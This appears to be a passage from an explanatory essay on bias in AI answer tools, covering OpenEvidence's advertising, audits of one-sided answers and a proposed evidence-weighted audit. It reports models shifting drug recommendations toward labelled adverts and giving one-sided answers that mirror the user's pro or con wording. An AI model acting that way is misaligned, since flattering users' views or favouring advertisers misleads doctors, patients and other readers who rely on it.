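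The developers' early plans included changing people's minds. Their slides, *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), quote a $5,000 bounty for a chatbot that would take people quickly through the “bad alignment bingo”, meaning common objections that the sponsor thought were mistaken. *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, which describes a forerunner, says its makers planned a feature to guide beginners through “the bad takes bingo” and were looking into how best to curate the dataset or favour some types of content. The *Alignment Chatbot* slides also list accurate information and citations for further fact-checking among the project's priorities.

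None of this shows that Stampy's answers are biased, and no audit seems to have tested them for bias. Its corpus is probably an advantage for questions about what a technical term means or what a particular researcher proposed. The risk is greater for questions on which informed people disagree widely, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A newcomer may also find Stampy's viewpoint harder to spot than Magisterium AI's, because “AI Safety” sounds like the name of a subject, while “Catholic AI” makes the position plain.

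### OpenEvidence's partners and advertisers

OpenEvidence doesn't declare a viewpoint. It promises clinicians “fully unbiased information” and is funded by advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. Its partnerships and advertising could each influence what doctors read.

Its content partners include the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which recommends yearly mammograms from 40, and the American College of Emergency Physicians, whose committee reviewed the two stroke drugs discussed at the start. The college announced that the platform would feature its policies and educational materials. Doctors benefit from having a medical society's own documents available, but if a rival society has no such agreement, the tool may have less of its material to quote. This makes the partnerships a possible but untested source of bias. Researchers could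 test for it by asking the tool about disputes in which only one side is a partner and counting how often each side appears.

The company's policy on advertising is firmer. OpenEvidence states that advertisers can never influence its answers, that the answers and adverts come from “fully unconnected systems”, and that it marks adverts clearly. It also refuses some categories, such as tobacco and products it considers dangerous or ineffective. These are the company's promises rather than an outside auditor's findings. The policy dates from August 2024, and the company can revise it at any time. The policy also allows contextual advertising, which usually means adverts matched to what the reader is looking at.

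An advert could therefore influence a doctor without changing a word of the answer. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites advice from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that journals should not sell adverts meant to sit beside editorial content about the same product, and argues that some AI tools now sell such adverts. EBSCO sells a competing tool, but the editors' advice is still a sensible standard.

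A November 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested what could happen if an advert did reach the model. Researchers gave 12 general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases, with or without a labelled drug advert placed just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advert and 47.6% with it. The effect was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026).

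The adverts mostly shifted the choice among appropriate drugs and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones. An accuracy test would therefore not have detected the influence. Readers probably would not have noticed it either, because only 29.9% of sampled written answers mentioned the advert.

The researchers did not test OpenEvidence, and if its two systems really are separate, an advert can't enter the model's input in this way. But the study shows that good scores on medical benchmarks can't confirm the separation. An auditor would have to compare answers to the same questions with the adverts switched on and off. This audit becomes more valuable as the tool spreads. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company began offering the tool free across whole hospital systems in December 2026. General assistants need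 the same audit, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it intended to put advertising in ChatGPT.

### What audits of one-sidedness have found

The largest audit so far, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covers general tools. In August 2025, it tested AI search engines and deep research modes on 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against, and a one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it was written in the most confident tone.

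| System | One-sided | One-sided and overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

These rates are high, but the questions invited one-sided answers. For example, a system would have failed if it only gave the reasons requested by “Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?” GPT-5's deep research mode also gave one-sided answers to both the “pro” and “con” versions of the same debate question, matching the user's wording each time. In such cases the slant comes from the person asking. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites research in which conversational AI search led people to see more of what they already agreed with, particularly when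 the system reinforced their view.

A general assistant can also have a slant. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites studies in which most AI search engines leaned left on key topics in politics, health and the environment. A user who switches from a specialist tool to avoid its builder's view may therefore get answers that mix the model's leanings with the user's own.

DeepTRACE's measure also ignores the strength of the evidence. An answer that correctly reported no link between vaccines and autism would count as one-sided if it gave no argument for a link, and would pass if it gave each side a paragraph.

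There is much less evidence on specialist tools. Chen tested ARCagent, four medical models and five general models on 1,200 questions about ME/CFS, including some about conflicts between guidelines. An automated judge checked how many of the expected points each answer covered.

| System | Score on guideline conflicts |
|---|---|
| Medical models | 54.6–73.1 |
| General models | 87.6–90.4 |
| ARCagent with ordinary retrieval | 86.2 |
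| ARCagent with its list of conflicts | 92.5 |

The medical models did worst, but they were much older, so their low scores may have little to do with medical training. The comparison within ARCagent is more useful because both versions use the same base model, Grok-4.20. That model scored 87.6 alone and 86.2 with ordinary retrieval, so searching a curated corpus didn't make it better at reporting disagreements, but the list of known conflicts did. When Chen removed the German institute's report, which supplied the dissenting view on CBT, the score fell only from 92.5 to 90.7, perhaps because the model already knew about the dispute.

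In this test, a single author evaluated their own tool, using a small model as the judge. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of answers, ARCagent's overall score (93.6) was slightly below Grok's (94.1). Chen also writes that, in one example, Grok failed to mention NICE's rejection of graded exercise therapy. The answer printed in the paper does mention it, but leaves out the German view.

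### In defence of a tool with a viewpoint

Users can allow for a tool's viewpoint more easily when it is declared. Someone who asks Magisterium AI about divorce knows to expect a Catholic answer and can also ask elsewhere. Knowing the viewpoint helps most when the user already knows roughly what the other side thinks, because someone who has never heard the case against an idea can't easily guess what a corpus that favours it has left out.

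Many users also want a tool with a viewpoint. A hospital may want every doctor to follow the same protocol, even if other hospitals do things differently, and a Catholic school may want Catholic answers. The doctors and pupils aren't misled as long as they know what they are using. But the hospital's patients haven't chosen the protocol, so a doctor should still tell a 44-year-old that other medical bodies give different advice about mammograms.

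A tool should take a side when the evidence is strong, because demanding balance on every question would also do harm. A tool that gave equal space to the CDC's new wording and the AAP's reply could leave parents thinking the science was evenly split, and some might put off a measles vaccination.

General assistants aren't neutral either. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, which set out how each company wants its models to behave, including on contested subjects. Anyone can read and criticise these rules, which is more than most specialist companies offer. But a model may not follow its published rules, and even when a rule calls for balanced answers, someone still has to decide which questions are open.

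### A test that takes evidence into account

A better audit would check whether an answer names the main rival positions, identifies who holds each, and weights them by the strength of their evidence. The auditors would first write an answer sheet with this information for every question. They should include people from opposing camps, because a panel from one camp would build its own view into the test. Radiologists and ACP members, for example, should be able to agree on what each other's organisation recommends, even if they disagree about who is right.

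The invented answers below show how the scoring would work.

| Invented answer | Names rivals | Attributes them | Weighs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: “Have one every year from 40”, citing the ACR | No | Only the ACR | No |
| Mammograms: “Experts disagree, so ask your doctor” | No | No | No |
| Mammograms: gives the ACR's, Task Force's and ACP's advice and explains the trade-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
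| Autism: “The CDC and the AAP disagree about whether vaccines could be a cause” | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autism: reports that large studies found no link, and explains why the CDC's new wording doesn't change that | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth answer could pass DeepTRACE's measure, although it might do more harm than any of the others. On questions of value, auditors should judge only the factual claims by their evidence. They should also check whether the answer makes clear whose values it applies. Magisterium AI could pass this check by writing “the Church teaches that”, without having to argue the opposing case.

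Auditors should ask each tool every question in neutral wording and in wordings that lean either way. If the answer changes with the wording, the tool is adapting to the user's apparent view. If the same slant appears every time, it probably comes from the builder or the base model, and running the base model without the corpus would help show which. Auditors should include general assistants in the same test and remove the tools' names from all the answers before graders see them.

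The answer sheets would need dates and regular updates. A sheet from October 2025 would have listed the CDC among the bodies stating that vaccines don't cause autism. Within weeks the CDC no longer stated this, so a tool repeating the sheet would have misreported the CDC's position, even though the claim about vaccines was still correct.
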